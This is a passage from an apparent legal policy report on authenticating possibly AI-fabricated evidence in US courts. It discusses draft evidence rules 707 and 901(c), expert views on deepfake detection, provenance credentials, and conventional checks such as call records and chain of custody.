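The United States has gone further than Canada in drafting rules for this kind of evidence, though none is in force. Grossman and Grimm (2025) distinguish two problems that need different treatment. In the first, the parties agree that AI produced the evidence, such as a facial-recognition match, but dispute its reliability. In the second, one party presents an item as real and the other says that AI fabricated it. The advisory committee has drafted Rule 707 for acknowledged AI output and Rule 901(c) for alleged deepfakes.

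The existing Rule 901 sets a low threshold, much like Canada's. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party claiming that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the scene would not normally be enough at that stage, because a good fake can also deceive the witness. The challenger would usually have to give notice before trial.

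In a September 2026 memo, the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, set out facts that could support the initial challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody, and independent evidence that contradicts the file. None is a detector's score, but Dahan's tools could help a judge find several of them, and a judge can understand and question them without trusting an algorithm's overall verdict.

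Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, have proposed a different second step. According to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), once a challenger had shown that a jury could reasonably find fabrication, the judge would admit the item only if its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. The two tests could lead to different rulings on a shocking video that is only slightly more likely to be real than fake. The committee's draft would admit it, assuming no other objection, while a judge applying the Grimm–Grossman test might exclude it because of the damage it would do if fake.

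Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The May 2026 version would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, unless other proof, such as validation tests, is convincing. Some critics feared that any such rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

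Both draft rules could apply to a single exhibit. If a party challenged a video and showed the jury a detector's score without calling an expert, Rule 901(c) would govern the video and Rule 707 the score. But most evidence rules do not bind American judges when they decide whether something is admissible, so a judge could consider the score when making that decision even if it would fail Rule 707. This leaves a gap for tools that a court runs itself.

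The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it put the revised text on hold until it had heard from technology experts that autumn. It also concluded that a deepfake rule was not needed for now, but wanted one ready in case that changed. Courts had reported few examples of deepfakes, and in a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, 15 of 931 responding judges said a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Starling Lab (2026) reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, still holds her 2020 view that courts already have sufficient tools.

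The survey counted challenges, so it could not include fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes one that a court discovered late. A confidential informant gave the American government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a person's indictment in Texas. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that convincing false evidence can lead to an indictment before anyone exposes it.

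The experts spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She said each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material.

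Norder's point is about human eyes and ears, so it doesn't rule out detection by software. If Anderson's prediction about software is right, though, a general deepfake detector for courts has poor prospects. Both speakers know the technology well, but they also work on labelling systems that would become more important if detection failed. Their comments don't prove that detection is impossible, but they are a good reason for Dahan's team not to rely on it alone in this part of the project.

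In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The committee had not adopted either draft.

### Detection software and the alternatives

Provenance records document where a genuine file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is developing content credentials for this purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, and software can later check whether the file still matches that record. Such a record could be strong evidence, but many genuine files don't have one, and sharing a file can remove it. A signature also can't prove that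 the scene wasn't staged.

According to Government Technology, Farid suggests that AI companies could store a fingerprint of every image they generate. A court could then ask OpenAI or Midjourney whether a disputed image was one of theirs. A match would be much more informative than a detector's score, but the absence of one would prove little, since a forger can run an open-weight generator on a home computer without any company recording the image. An ordinary digital fingerprint also changes completely if someone crops the picture, so the companies would need a type that still matches after small edits.

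Older ways of checking evidence are often better than detectors. Suppose the landlord in the flooding case offers a recording of a phone call in which the tenant agrees to move out in April, and the tenant says the voice is fake. The judge can order the landlord to produce the original file and explain how he made it. The phone company may have a record of the call, and the parties may have exchanged messages that day. If the company's record shows a call of 40 seconds and the recording lasts four minutes, the judge has good reason to doubt the recording without using a detector. If the call record, the original file and the later messages all fit the landlord's account, one detector's flag should not outweigh them.

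Each of these methods can also fail. The landlord may have replaced his phone, and witnesses can lie or be mistaken. A chain of custody, the record of who has held a file and when, can be perfect even if the file was fake before the record began. An expert can examine the file in detail and answer questions in court, but may cost more than the dispute is worth, so both Canadian teams want cheaper tools.

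Detection software would help most when the two parties contradict each other and there are no other records. But the exhibit in such a case is often a forwarded copy of unknown origin, and detectors work worst on those.

The most promising use of OpenJustice here may be a reasoning flow for authentication. It could have the judge check whether the original file exists, who made it, who has held it since, and what other evidence confirms or contradicts it. If there was a specific reason for doubt, the judge could then run a detector, and the flow would record the detector's error rate for that type of file or that it gave no answer. Judges could use such a checklist even if detectors never become reliable, and it would fit the lab's expertise better than trying to keep up with new image generators.
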